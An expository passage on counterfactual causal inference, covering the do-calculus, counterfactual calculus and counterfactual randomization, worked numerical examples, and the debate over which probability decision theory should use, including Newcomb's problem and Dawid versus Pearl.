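### The do-calculus in potential responses

Pearl's rules can't be applied directly to P(Y_x = y | x′), because X would have to appear both as an action and as evidence. The version of the do-calculus by Shpitser and colleagues removes this obstacle. Pearl's Rule 2, for example, becomes

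P(Y_xz = y | W_xz = w) = P(Y_x = y | Z_x = z, W_x = w),

where Y_xz is the outcome if someone sets both X and Z. The analyst checks the rules' conditions on the split graph described earlier. Since the natural value of X has its own node there, it can serve as evidence about people on whom someone imposes a different value. If X doesn't appear among the outcomes or the evidence, the new rules are equivalent to Pearl's.

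In the fertiliser example, suppose we want to know how the fields that farmers fertilised would have done without fertiliser. In the split graph, soil is the only connection between the farmer's choice and the harvest without fertiliser. Given the soil, Rule 1 therefore allows us to drop the evidence that the farmer fertilised the field. Rule 2 then replaces the potential response with the harvests of unfertilised fields:

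P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 0, z) P(z | X = 1).

This is back-door adjustment, except that the weights are the shares of good and poor soil among fertilised fields. It gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, compared with the actual 0.72.

Each expression in do-calculus refers to a single intervention. A question about how schooling would affect today's low-skilled people involves both the skill they have now and the skill they would have with schooling, and a do-calculus expression can't include both.

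### Rules for several worlds at once

Correa and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, give three rules, which they call the counterfactual calculus, for expressions that combine any number of worlds. Below, w* stands for any other facts in the expression, which may come from different worlds.

Rule 1 (consistency):

P(Y_x = y, X = x, w*) = P(Y = y, X = x, w*).

This holds in every graph. Y and X may also have further subscripts, as long as they share them.

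Rule 2 (independence):

P(Y_r = y | X_t = x, w*) = P(Y_r = y | w*)

if w* d-separates Y_r from X_t in a graph called the ancestral multi-world network.

Rule 3 (exclusion):

P(Y_xz = y, w*) = P(Y_z = y, w*)

if X can't affect Y once someone has set Z.

The network for Rule 2 contains the potential responses in the expression and their ancestors, each in its own world. Hidden common causes connect versions of the same variable in different worlds, and variables joined by a two-headed arc in the original graph. For today's skill (Z) and salary with schooling (Y_x), the network has the arrows X → Z and Z_x → Y_x, and a hidden factor affects both Z and Z_x, so today's skill is again a collider.

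Correa and Bareinboim proved that d-separation in this network finds every independence that the graph guarantees. The network's size grows only in proportion to the number of worlds. D-separation in a twin network can miss some independences, and checking independence with counterfactual graphs could require exponentially many graphs.

The smoking question shows how the rules work together. Let x be no smoking and x′ smoking. Start by summing over the tar that smokers would have had without smoking:

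P(Y_x = y | x′) = Σ_z P(Y_x = y, Z_x = z | x′).

- Rule 1 changes Y_x to Y_xz, because setting tar to the value it would have anyway makes no difference.
- Rule 3 changes Y_xz to Y_z, because smoking affects cancer only through tar.
- Rule 2 splits the joint probability into P(Y_z = y | x′) P(Z_x = z), because nothing connects Z_x to X or Y_z in the network.
- Rule 2 followed by Rule 1 turns these factors into P(y | x′, z) and P(z | x).

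The result is

P(Y_x = y | x′) = Σ_z P(y | x′, z) P(z | x).

This weights the cancer risks of smokers with and without tar by how common tar is among non-smokers, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. It requires no trial, and smoking can have any number of levels.

Each of Pearl's rules follows from the new ones:

| Pearl's rule | How to derive it in the counterfactual calculus |
|---|---|
| Rule 1: add or delete an observation | Apply the independence rule within one world |
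| Rule 2: exchange an action and an observation | Add the observation with the independence rule, then remove the action with the consistency rule |
| Rule 3: add or delete an action, if it can't affect the evidence | Apply the exclusion rule |
| Rule 3: the same, if the action variable is an ancestor of the evidence | Apply the independence, consistency and independence rules in turn |

The independence rule therefore generalises Pearl's Rule 1 from one world to several. The exclusion rule generalises the simplest case of his Rule 3. It applies even when the rest of the expression contains facts from other worlds, because removing an irrelevant action does not change any individual's outcome. The consistency rule has no separate counterpart in the do-calculus, but it is implicit in Rule 2.

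Correa and Bareinboim proved that their rules are complete for identifying counterfactuals from observational and experimental data. They did this by translating the steps of the 2021 algorithm into rules, so their proof, like the algorithm, assumes that each data set covers all the observed variables. The proof does not apply when data sets cover only some of those variables, as the three school surveys do in the 2026 counterexample to the do-calculus.

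*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the consistency and exclusion rules to find counterfactual assignments of variables that make no difference to a decision maker's reward.

### Counterfactual randomization

All of these methods start from observations and ordinary experiments. An ordinary experiment on X replaces its natural value, so nobody learns what that value would have been, and every effect of X responds to the new value. In 2015 Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl described an alternative, now called counterfactual randomization. The experimenter records the natural value of X, then changes the value that some of its effects respond to, while the other effects still respond to the natural value.

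*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a hypothetical officer at a drug treatment programme who decides which participants receive counselling. For each participant, the officer first records what they would normally decide, and a random device then makes the actual decision. The results directly show how counselling affects people the officer would have turned away. In the invented data, 35% of them succeed without counselling and 65% with it.

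In this case the subtraction formula gives the same answer from ordinary data. The officer normally sends 85% of participants to counselling, and 15% of those succeed. If everyone received counselling, 22.5% would succeed. The probability that someone in the 15% not normally sent would succeed with counselling is therefore (0.225 − 0.85 × 0.15)/0.15 = 0.65. The new procedure is more useful when the treatment has more than two values or affects the outcome by several routes.

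In the paper's main example, an auditor wants to know whether software that issues speeding tickets from video footage is biased against certain car colours. Let X be the colour, Z whether the driver is speeding, and Y whether the software issues a ticket. Colour may influence the software directly, because colour and speeding were correlated in its training data. It may also influence speed, for example if other drivers react to a red car. Unlabelled road obstacles can affect both the driver's speed and the software's decision, so the causal graph has an arc Z ↔ Y.

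The direct influence of colour is the natural direct effect. For a change from colour x′ to colour x, it is

P(Y_{x, Z_x′} = 1) − P(Y_x′ = 1).

The first term is called a nested counterfactual. It is the probability of a ticket if the car had colour x but the driver's speed were what it would have been with colour x′. Correa and colleagues show how to remove the nesting, by summing over the possible speeds:

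P(Y_{x, Z_x′} = 1) = Σ_z P(Y_xz = 1, Z_x′ = z).

Observational and experimental data are sometimes enough to determine a counterfactual quantity. In one example, exercise affects heart disease both directly and through cholesterol, and exercise and cholesterol have an unobserved common cause. Observational data and an experiment on exercise then determine the natural direct effect. In the traffic example, however, the arc puts Z and Y in the same c-component, and the sum requires X to be x for the ticket and x′ for the speed. ID* therefore fails, even if the auditor knows the results of every ordinary experiment.

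But the auditor can edit the footage. This changes the colour that the software receives without changing the real car or how anyone drove. Raghavan and Bareinboim then need only three lines:

P(Y_{x, Z} = 1 | X = x′)

= P(Y_{x, Z_x′} = 1 | X = x′)

= P(Y_{x, Z_x′} = 1).

The first line is the share of tickets when the auditor changes cars of colour x′ to colour x in the footage. The second line follows by consistency, because the real speed of a car with colour x′ is the speed it has under x′. The third line follows by d-separation, because in this graph colour has no common cause with speed or tickets.

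For instance, suppose the software issues tickets to 10% of grey cars, 14% of the same cars when the auditor makes them red in the footage, and 20% of real red cars. The natural direct effect of being red is then 4 percentage points. The other 6 points of the total effect arise because drivers of red cars drive at different speeds.

If people who buy red cars also look different to the software, the third line no longer holds. The auditor could then assign real cars to drivers at random before editing the footage. Similar randomization may not be possible for other variables. For example, no experimenter can make a smoker's lungs respond as if the person had never smoked while the rest of the body responds to the smoke. Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge that counterfactual randomization isn't always feasible or desirable.

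### What counterfactual data can determine

Raghavan and Bareinboim developed an algorithm that accepts data from counterfactual randomization along with observations and ordinary experiments. It splits a query into smaller probabilities, one for each c-component, and looks for each in the available data sets. For the traffic query, it needs P(Y_xz = 1, Z_x′ = z). Earlier algorithms reject this probability as inconsistent, but the new one obtains it from the edited footage. If it can't find one of the smaller probabilities, it reports failure. The two researchers proved that the algorithm is complete, using a counterfactual version of the hedge.

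How much can such data determine? A distribution is realizable if an experimenter can draw samples directly from it. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, study the distributions that counterfactual randomization makes realizable. They divide them into two layers between the interventional level, layer 2, and the full counterfactual level, layer 3:

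- Layer 2.25 allows one randomization per variable. All the variable's effects respond to the new value, but the experimenter also records the natural value.
- Layer 2.5 allows different effects of a variable to receive different values.

Suppose two reviewers read the same job application. An experimenter who records the applicant's real name and gives both reviewers the same false name produces data in layer 2.25. Giving each reviewer a different name produces data in layer 2.5. If both reviewers instead read a single summary that a clerk wrote from the application, they can't receive summaries based on different names. The joint distribution of their responses to such summaries then lies beyond layer 2.5. The layer of a query therefore depends on the causal graph.

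In their main theorem, Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that without further assumptions, no query beyond layer 2.5 is identifiable from realizable data, whatever the graph. Any query in layers 2, 2.25 or 2.5 is identifiable from lower-layer data in at least some graphs.

A query beyond layer 2.5 involves two versions of the same variable, such as a person's skill with and without schooling. The two versions therefore belong to the same c-component, and the algorithm requires their joint probability. But an experimenter can measure each variable only once per person, so no realizable data set contains both versions. The algorithm therefore fails, and because it is complete, no other method could succeed.

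This connects being able to sample from a distribution with being able to calculate it from other data. If a distribution is identifiable from realizable data, an experimenter with unlimited powers of counterfactual randomization could also sample from it. The reverse doesn't hold for every kind of data. For example, the auditor could sample from the distribution needed for the natural direct effect, but couldn't calculate it from ordinary experiments.

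### Testing the schooling query

The theorem comes with a simple test from an earlier paper by the same two researchers. The test starts with a list of the potential responses in a query and all their ancestors, each in its own world. The query lies within layer 2.5 if and only if the list doesn't contain two different versions of the same variable.

In the schooling example, schooling X affects salary Y only through skill Z. The table applies the test to several questions about it.

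| Question | Variables on the list | Within layer 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Salary after schooling, among people who then have skill z | Y_x, Z_x | Yes |
| Salary that people who didn't go to school would have had with schooling | Y_x, Z_x, X | Yes |
| Salary that people with skill z today would have had with schooling | Y_x, Z_x, Z, X | No, because of Z and Z_x |
| Salary that people with reunion invitations today would have had with schooling | Y_x, Z_x, invitation, X | Yes |

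The first question is about P(y | do(x), z) and the third is about P(Y_x = y | z). Therefore, no combination of surveys, trials and counterfactual randomization can determine the third without further assumptions. This agrees with the earlier comparison of Models A and B, which fit the same data but gave 0.527 and 0.618 for people with low skill today. Counterfactual randomization would not distinguish them either. For example, editing the schooling on job applicants' CVs would show how employers react to schooling, but not how each applicant's skill would have changed with different schooling.

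The query passes the test if the evidence is a reunion invitation. Schooling affects invitations too, but they don't affect salary, so the invitation that a person would receive with schooling is not on the list. The query also passes if the evidence is year of birth, which is the same with or without schooling.

If researchers recorded adults' skill today, sent them to school and measured what they earned later, the results would show the effect of going to school from now on, but not what the same adults would be earning today if they had gone to school as children. Today's skill and later skill would be separate variables in the graph, and today's skill would be ordinary evidence from before the intervention.

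The probability of necessity also fails the test, because its list contains both the actual outcome and the outcome without exposure. The theorem means only that the graph can't guarantee an answer for every possible dataset, so particular data can still give one. In Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit over a drug, for example, the lower bound was 100%, so the probability had to be 100%.

### Assumptions that go further

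*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides earlier work into two approaches. One restricts the causal structure, as the algorithms above do with a graph. The other restricts the mechanisms, meaning the equations.

The second approach can work for the schooling query. If schooling never lowers anyone's skill, Model B is impossible and the answer is 0.527, as in Model A. Knowing that the equations are linear can also be enough, as in the earlier skill and homework examples.

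Another such assumption is rank preservation, the subject of *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025). It means that people's outcomes would rank in the same order whatever treatment everyone received. For example, a student who would outscore 80% of the others on an exam if everyone had a tutor would also outscore 80% if nobody did. Data from two randomised groups, one with tutors and one without, would then be enough to work out the score each student would have had in the other group. But a trial can't test the assumption directly, because each student takes the exam either with a tutor or without one. If tutors help weak students enough to overtake strong ones, the individual predictions are wrong even though the trial's averages are correct.

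### Tighter bounds

Without such assumptions, researchers can still calculate bounds. An example is the proportion of smokers with cancer who would have it even if they had never smoked, P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1), which lies beyond layer 2.5. This example ignores the data on tar for simplicity.

Of all smokers, 76% have cancer and 44% would have it if they had not smoked. At least 76 + 44 − 100 = 20% of smokers are in both groups, and at most 44% are. So between 26% (20/76) and 58% (44/76) of the smokers with cancer would have had it anyway. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive the general form of these bounds and prove that they are the narrowest possible when an experimenter has measured P(Y_x = y | x′) by counterfactual randomization.

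They compare them with bounds from observations and ordinary experiments, which would be 0 and 74% in this example. But their formula for these wider bounds doesn't fully use the observational data, because it treats the smokers' cancer rate without smoking as unknown. When the treatment has two values, the subtraction formula gives that rate as 44%. So the wider bounds are not the narrowest that ordinary data allow, contrary to their claim. Tian and Pearl's bound from 2000 already implies that at most 58% of the smokers with cancer would have had it anyway.

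With three or more treatments, counterfactual randomization does add information. In the example of light and heavy smokers, ordinary data can only establish that the heavy smokers' cancer rate, had they not smoked, would be between 0 and 88%. A trial could measure this rate directly by recording how much each person would choose to smoke and then assigning them to smoke or not. Raghavan and Bareinboim also simulated a version of the traffic example with three car colours and hidden common causes of colour and tickets. Counterfactual data narrowed the range of possible values for a query beyond layer 2.5, and the range for the natural direct effect shrank to the true value.

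## Which probability a decision maker needs: the argument since 1978

Decision theory usually recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under that option. Pearl points out that using P(y | x) as this probability leads to some absurd decisions. Patients would stay away from doctors, because people who see a doctor are more likely to be seriously ill. Doctors might recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to a patient whose sex they don't know. This can happen if the sex that takes the drug more often also recovers less often.

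In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Their rule is

EU(x) = Σ_y P(if I did x, y would result) × D(y),

where D(y) is the desirability of outcome y. In a structural causal model, the sentence "if I did x, y would result" is true of an individual u when Y_x(u) = y. Its probability is therefore P(Y_x = y), which is the same as P(y | do(x)). The sentence has the grammar of a counterfactual, but its probability is interventional, because it doesn't combine facts from different worlds.

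Some other versions of the theory use imaging, David Lewis's alternative to conditioning. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory uses P(y | x), and causal decision theory uses P(y | do(x)). Their best-known conflict is Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she predicts correctly for 99% of the players who take one box and 99% of those who take both.

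Let X be the choice and M the contents of the opaque box. Both depend on the player's disposition C, which the predictor has studied, so the graph contains X ← C → M. Conditioning on the choice gives these average winnings:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

The intervention do(x) deletes the arrow from C to X. The choice then gives no information about the opaque box, which contains the million with some probability m whatever the player does:

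One box: $1,000,000 × m

Both boxes: $1,000,000 × m + $1,000.

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends one box, and causal decision theory recommends both, which is better by $1,000 for every value of m.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Meek and Glymour suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers can both follow the same rule, maximising expected utility using conditional probabilities, but that they condition on different events. One-boxers condition on the act, and two-boxers condition on an intervention that brings it about, which in Pearl's enlarged model is the event F = do(x). On this view, they disagree about whether someone who makes a decision is intervening. Pearl and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock have also based causal decision theory on interventions.

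In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern argues that a player who treats the choice as an intervention assumes that the predictor couldn't foresee it, despite the predictor's excellent record. A two-boxer can reply that a choice is genuine only if no other factor in the model causes it, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the player should choose as if intervening, while being almost certain that the choice isn't an intervention.

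The do-operator also does not specify which variable the player sets. *Decision theory: Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, a blog post, notes that setting the action leads to taking both boxes, but that one could instead model the agent as setting its own inner workings. In the graph above, that would be an intervention on C, which affects both the prediction and the choice. If the predictor stays 99% accurate, taking one box is again worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The two-box answer therefore assumes that the player controls the act but not the disposition that the predictor studied.

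### Schwarz's objections to interventions

Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three objections to Meek and Glymour's proposal. One is that the required interventions may not exist. The player's disposition C may completely determine the choice X, and the predictor may make mistakes only because she has imperfect information about C. Nothing can then set X independently of C, so there is no event F = do(x) to condition on. The player still has a decision to make, as does a robot whose program determines what it does.

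This is a serious problem for Meek and Glymour, but not for Pearl, whose do(x) is a hypothetical change that can replace the equation for X even if X always equals C. Stern points out, however, that P(y | do(x)) is then not a true conditional probability. Using it means asking what would be likely under a hypothetical act, which evidential decision theorists don't do. So causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about the decision rule after all.

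Another objection is that an event can be an intervention in the technical sense without being anyone's decision. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in a player's muscles sometimes cause the player to take one box. The fluctuations are independent of the player's disposition, so they count as interventions. But the player has no control over them, and they don't respond to the player's beliefs or desires, so it is unclear why the fluctuations should bear on whether taking one box is a good choice.

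Interventions that override the agent's choice can still show what an act causes, just as randomly assigning a drug in a trial shows what it does to patients who didn't choose it. In Newcomb's problem, the winnings depend only on what the boxes contain and which ones the player takes, so the player wins the same amount whether the movement is involuntary or deliberate. This answer doesn't work if the outcome also depends on how the act came about.

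Schwarz takes the remaining objection from an earlier paper by Stern. It concerns a decision maker who is unsure which causal model is true. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Under one hypothesis, 90% of people freely decide to smoke and 90% get cancer. Under the other, both figures are 10%. Under each hypothesis, the decision and cancer are independent, and the decision maker considers the two hypotheses equally likely.

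The probability of cancer is then 50%. But a decision to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability to 90%. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 given a decision to smoke, and 0.18 given a decision not to. Conditioning on an intervention thus makes smoking look dangerous, although the decision maker is certain that it is harmless.

Stern's remedy was to calculate the expected utility under each hypothesis k separately, and then average using the current probabilities of the hypotheses:

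EU(x) = Σ_k P(k) Σ_y P(y | do(x), k) D(y).

The probability of cancer is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either decision. Pearl's do(x) gives the same result if we include the uncertainty about k among the background factors, because an intervention does not change them. The objection therefore applies to conditioning on F = do(x) when F is correlated with k, but not to replacing an equation.

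Schwarz goes further and argues that decision makers don't need interventions if the hypotheses are specific enough. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the million is in the box and the other is that it isn't. Given either hypothesis, the choice provides no further information about the contents, so P(y | x, k) is enough to show that taking both boxes is better.

This works by Rule 2, because the hypothesis k blocks the back-door path between the choice and the contents of the box, so P(y | do(x), k) = P(y | x, k). But choosing suitable hypotheses takes causal knowledge. In the schooling example, someone who used levels of future skill as the hypotheses would wrongly conclude that schooling has no effect on salary. Schwarz avoids this by using causal models as the hypotheses. His formula doesn't contain the do-operator, but to use it the decision maker must still separate what the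 act affects from what it doesn't.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue Meek and Glymour's idea. He illustrates the difficulty with two forecasters, one of whom is right. The pessimist gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, while the optimist gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent, and a listener trusts both forecasters equally. If it rains in New Orleans, the pessimist becomes more credible, so the listener's probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 60% to 67%.

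If both forecasters had given the same chance of rain, seeing rain would not have favoured either of them. Likewise, a choice is not evidence for one causal hypothesis over another if every hypothesis gives it the same probability. Stern therefore considers the view that a choice is genuine only if every option has an equal chance. If the view is correct, conditioning on an intervention gives the causal theorist's answer in ordinary cases, but Stern doesn't settle whether it is.

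### The option of doing nothing

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) defends the interventionist rule with cases that don't involve predictors. Suppose your computer occasionally freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you don't know how to fix it. You have two reasons to leave it alone. Doing so won't change how well it works, and interfering will probably make it worse. Vassend argues that evidential decision theory can't accommodate both.

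Suppose half of all days are cold, and a control system turns the heating on when the weather is cold and off when it is warm, with 95% accuracy. The room is comfortable exactly when the heating suits the weather, so it is comfortable on 95% of days. If the owner overrides the system and keeps the heating always on, or always off, this falls to 50%. An interventionist represents doing nothing by leaving the whole model unchanged, so the probability of comfort stays at 95%.

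In evidential decision theory, the overall probability of comfort is an average over what the owner might do. If the owner has a 10% chance of overriding the system, this average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. Learning that the owner will leave the heating alone then raises the probability to 0.95. So an evidential theorist can't say both that doing nothing leaves the probability unchanged and that every kind of interference lowers it.

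Vassend's proof has a gap, however. It requires only that some assignment of probabilities to acts fit the decision maker's other beliefs, not that the decision maker actually assign them. One assignment that fits makes it certain that the owner does nothing, and both statements can then be true. The proof must therefore also assume that interference has some chance of happening.

Both theories also recommend leaving the heating alone, since 95% is better than 50%. Vassend's objection is about the reasoning behind this advice. With evidential probabilities, the owner can't simply use the heating's past record as the overall probability that it will work, because that probability also depends on what the owner might do. An evidential theorist could use the record as the probability given that nobody interferes. But Vassend argues that if evidential theorists may use causal reasoning to choose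 their probabilities, the two theories hardly differ.

### Evidence about the decision maker's own case

Decision makers usually know something about the case, such as a patient's age or a blood test result. If the act can't affect this evidence z, then P(y | do(x), z) = P(Y_x = y | z), as shown earlier, so they can use either expression. This covers almost all ordinary decisions, because people normally learn z before they act.

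The expressions can differ if someone knows in advance about an effect of their own act. In Stern's example, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight, and she has to decide whether to start smoking. Underweight babies do better on average if their mothers smoked, because when the mother didn't smoke, the low weight is often caused by a genetic condition.

Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, which always makes them underweight, and that 80% of them survive. All other babies survive, but half of them are underweight if their mothers smoke, and none are if their mothers don't. If no mothers smoked, 80% of underweight babies would survive. If all mothers smoked, 550 of every 1,000 babies would be underweight and 530 of those would survive, or 96%. Choosing by P(y | do(x), z) would therefore favour smoking, although smoking saves no babies in this example.

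The counterfactual probability P(Y_x = y | z) leads to the right decision here because it concerns a fixed group, the babies who will in fact be underweight, and each of them would have the same outcome whether or not the mother smoked. The decision maker needs this probability only because she has an oracle.

The decision maker's own inclination is a more realistic kind of evidence. Someone about to choose x′ can ask how likely y would be under x instead, and the answer is the counterfactual probability P(Y_x = y | x′). In Newcomb's problem, suppose the inclination reveals everything the predictor knew. A player inclined to take both boxes can then expect $11,000 from taking both or $10,000 from taking one. A player inclined to take one box can expect $991,000 from taking both or $990,000 from taking one. The expected gain from taking both boxes is $1,000 higher in either case.

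Some evidential theorists have used this to argue that their theory also recommends taking both boxes, because once the player has noticed the inclination, the choice gives no further information about the prediction. In graphical terms, conditioning on the inclination blocks the back-door path. But Stern notes that the argument fails if the predictor also foresees whether players will follow their inclinations.

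P(y | x) remains the right probability for predictions made after the choice. In a letter suggesting a rule like Gibbard and Harper's, Stalnaker (1980) wrote that someone who has rationally taken both boxes should bet that the million isn't there. This is no reason to regret the choice, because choosing differently would have changed the fair odds for the bet but not the contents of the box.

### The slot machines

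In other cases an inclination does change which option is best. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines. A gambler's preference between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino programs the machines to detect both conditions and to pay less on the machine the gambler is likely to choose. The four situations in the table are equally common.

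| Gambler | Lights | Preferred machine | Chance of winning there | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, whichever machine they prefer. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor and assign them to machines at random. These gamblers win exactly 30% of the time on each machine, and the casino passes the inspection.

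Neither the observed rates nor the experimental ones favour either machine. But the table implies that gamblers who always play the machine they *don't* prefer would win 45% of the time. They can find this out without knowing how the casino sets the payouts. Half of all gamblers prefer machine 1, so the earlier subtraction formula gives the chance that someone who prefers machine 2 would win on machine 1:

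P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 2) = (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45.

Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose choosing the x that maximises the average of Y_x given the inclination x′. They tested this rule in 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. A standard learning algorithm that ignored inclinations did no better than random choice. Its average regret was 150, meaning that it expected about 150 fewer wins than the best possible play. Using the inclination as evidence reduced the regret to 11. The regret fell to about 1 when the algorithm also started with data on how gamblers do when they follow their inclinations and gave extra weight to the machine that looked better.

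In a second version of the game, machine 1 looks better in observational data and machine 2 looks better in experimental data. Gamblers who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time and those who choose machine 2 win 15%, but in a randomised experiment machine 2 pays out slightly more often, at 37.5% against 35%. Everyone would again do better by going against their inclination. People who prefer machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and people who prefer machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1.

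These examples don't refute causal decision theory, because an inclination exists before the act and we can give it its own variable, I. The expression P(y | do(x), I = x′) then equals P(Y_x = y | x′). The experiment looked uninformative because the inspectors didn't record which machine each gambler would have chosen. The advice assumes that a gambler's inclination arises in the same way as in the data. A gambler who knows the advice may start to feel inclined towards the other machine, and that inclination would no longer carry the same information.

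### Dawid's case against counterfactuals

Counterfactuals may be unnecessary if decisions require only interventional probabilities. Philip Dawid thought that most researchers could do without them. In his comment on Pearl's 1995 paper, he preferred Pearl's earlier formulation, which adds intervention variables to the graph. The effect of an intervention depends only on the conditional distributions in the model, and these are much easier to estimate than the equations that produce them.

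Dawid distinguished questions about the effects of causes, such as whether a treatment will help, from questions about the causes of effects, such as whether Mr A's exposure to radiation at work caused his child's leukaemia. To answer the leukaemia question, a court has to assess what would have happened to the child without the exposure, and Dawid agreed that this requires a counterfactual model.

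He doubted that researchers could usually build one. Counterfactual probabilities are "almost by definition, inaccessible to direct empirical study", and he expected bounds on them to be useful mainly when the data almost determine the equations. To learn the equations, researchers would have to observe the background factors and break the whole mechanism into nearly deterministic parts, which is impossible in most sciences. The conclusions would also depend heavily on the choice of model.

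This is too pessimistic about some counterfactual probabilities, since counterfactual randomization can measure the gamblers' 45% directly. But it fits Mr A's case well, because the question there is about the probability of necessity, which even unlimited counterfactual randomization can't generally determine. Courts have to reach a verdict in such cases, so some decision makers need an answer to a counterfactual question.

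Dawid later developed a framework for causal inference without potential responses, which he set out at length in a 2021 paper. The framework keeps the intervention variable F, and analysts state all their causal assumptions as independences involving F. In the fertiliser example, they would assume that the harvest is independent of F given the soil and the fertiliser.

The framework also includes a variable, here written X*, for the treatment a person would have received without any intervention. It can therefore describe people who would naturally choose x′ but are given x. For the gamblers, the relevant probability is P(y | X* = x′, F = x), which contains no potential responses and is 45% if x differs from x′. So a decision maker can use an inclination as evidence without counterfactual notation.

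Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, questions Dawid's focus on decisions. He argues that many studies aim to establish a scientific relationship, and that a single study usually affects policy only as part of a large body of evidence. He also sees no reason the framework must use graphs without loops, though he thinks the framework's flexibility could be an advantage.

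Shpitser praises the framework for requiring interventions only on some of the variables. Pearl's derivation of the front-door formula involves setting the tar in people's lungs, which nobody can do directly. Shpitser derives the same formula using only an intervention on smoking. The main steps, in the notation used here, are:

- P(z | F = x) = P(z | x), because tar depends only on whether the person actually smokes.
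- P(X* = x′ | z, F = x) = P(x′), because when smoking is imposed on everyone, a person's tar gives no information about whether they would have smoked anyway.
- P(y | X* = x′, z, F = x) = P(y | x′, z), because imposed smoking can affect cancer only through tar.

Combining these gives Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′), as before. Shpitser adds that it isn't obvious how to find such derivations in general when only some interventions are allowed.

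### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, accepts that Dawid's framework can do everything the do-calculus can, including choosing variables to adjust for and applying results to new populations. But the framework gives up the counterfactual level, which Pearl says includes the probabilities of causation, questions about the causes of effects, personalised decision making and much of the analysis of direct and indirect effects.

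He also argues that the framework can't avoid causal language. Suppose the graph has arrows U → X, U → Y and X → Y. An intervention on X then gives no information about U, so F is independent of U. If we reverse all three arrows, F is independent of Y instead. Yet both graphs fit the same observational data, because neither implies any independence among X, Y and U. An analyst therefore has to know the direction of the arrows before stating any assumptions about F.

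Pearl thinks people store this knowledge as something like a graph of which variables respond to which. After 37 years with Dawid's notation, he still couldn't tell whether a list of independences left something out, but he could easily check a graph. He adds that arrows make sense even where intervention is impossible, as when we say the moon causes tides.

This shows that Dawid's assumptions need causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has to come before any thought of intervention. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, starts from a decision maker who chooses which variables to set and then bets on the rest. The decision maker might bet differently on a man's earnings after seeing that he chose to go to college than after forcing him to go. By Schenone's definition, education causes earnings for this decision maker if changing the imposed level of education, with everything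 else held fixed, changes their beliefs about earnings. Schenone proves that if the decision maker's preferences satisfy three axioms, a unique causal graph represents those preferences. Calculating the effects from observational probabilities requires a fourth axiom.

How much a decision maker loses by not having counterfactual probabilities depends on what they value. Suppose a drug raises survival from 50% to 60%. It might save 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it might save 50% and kill 40% who would otherwise have lived. A doctor who cares only about how many patients survive should give the drug in either case, because for that doctor the expected utility of treatment depends only on P(y | do(x)).

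A doctor who considers it worse to kill a patient than to let one die needs to know which case is real. If each death the drug causes counts for more than 1.25 lives saved, the doctor should give the drug in the first case and withhold it in the second. An ordinary trial can't distinguish the two cases, because in both 60% of patients survive with the drug and 50% without it.
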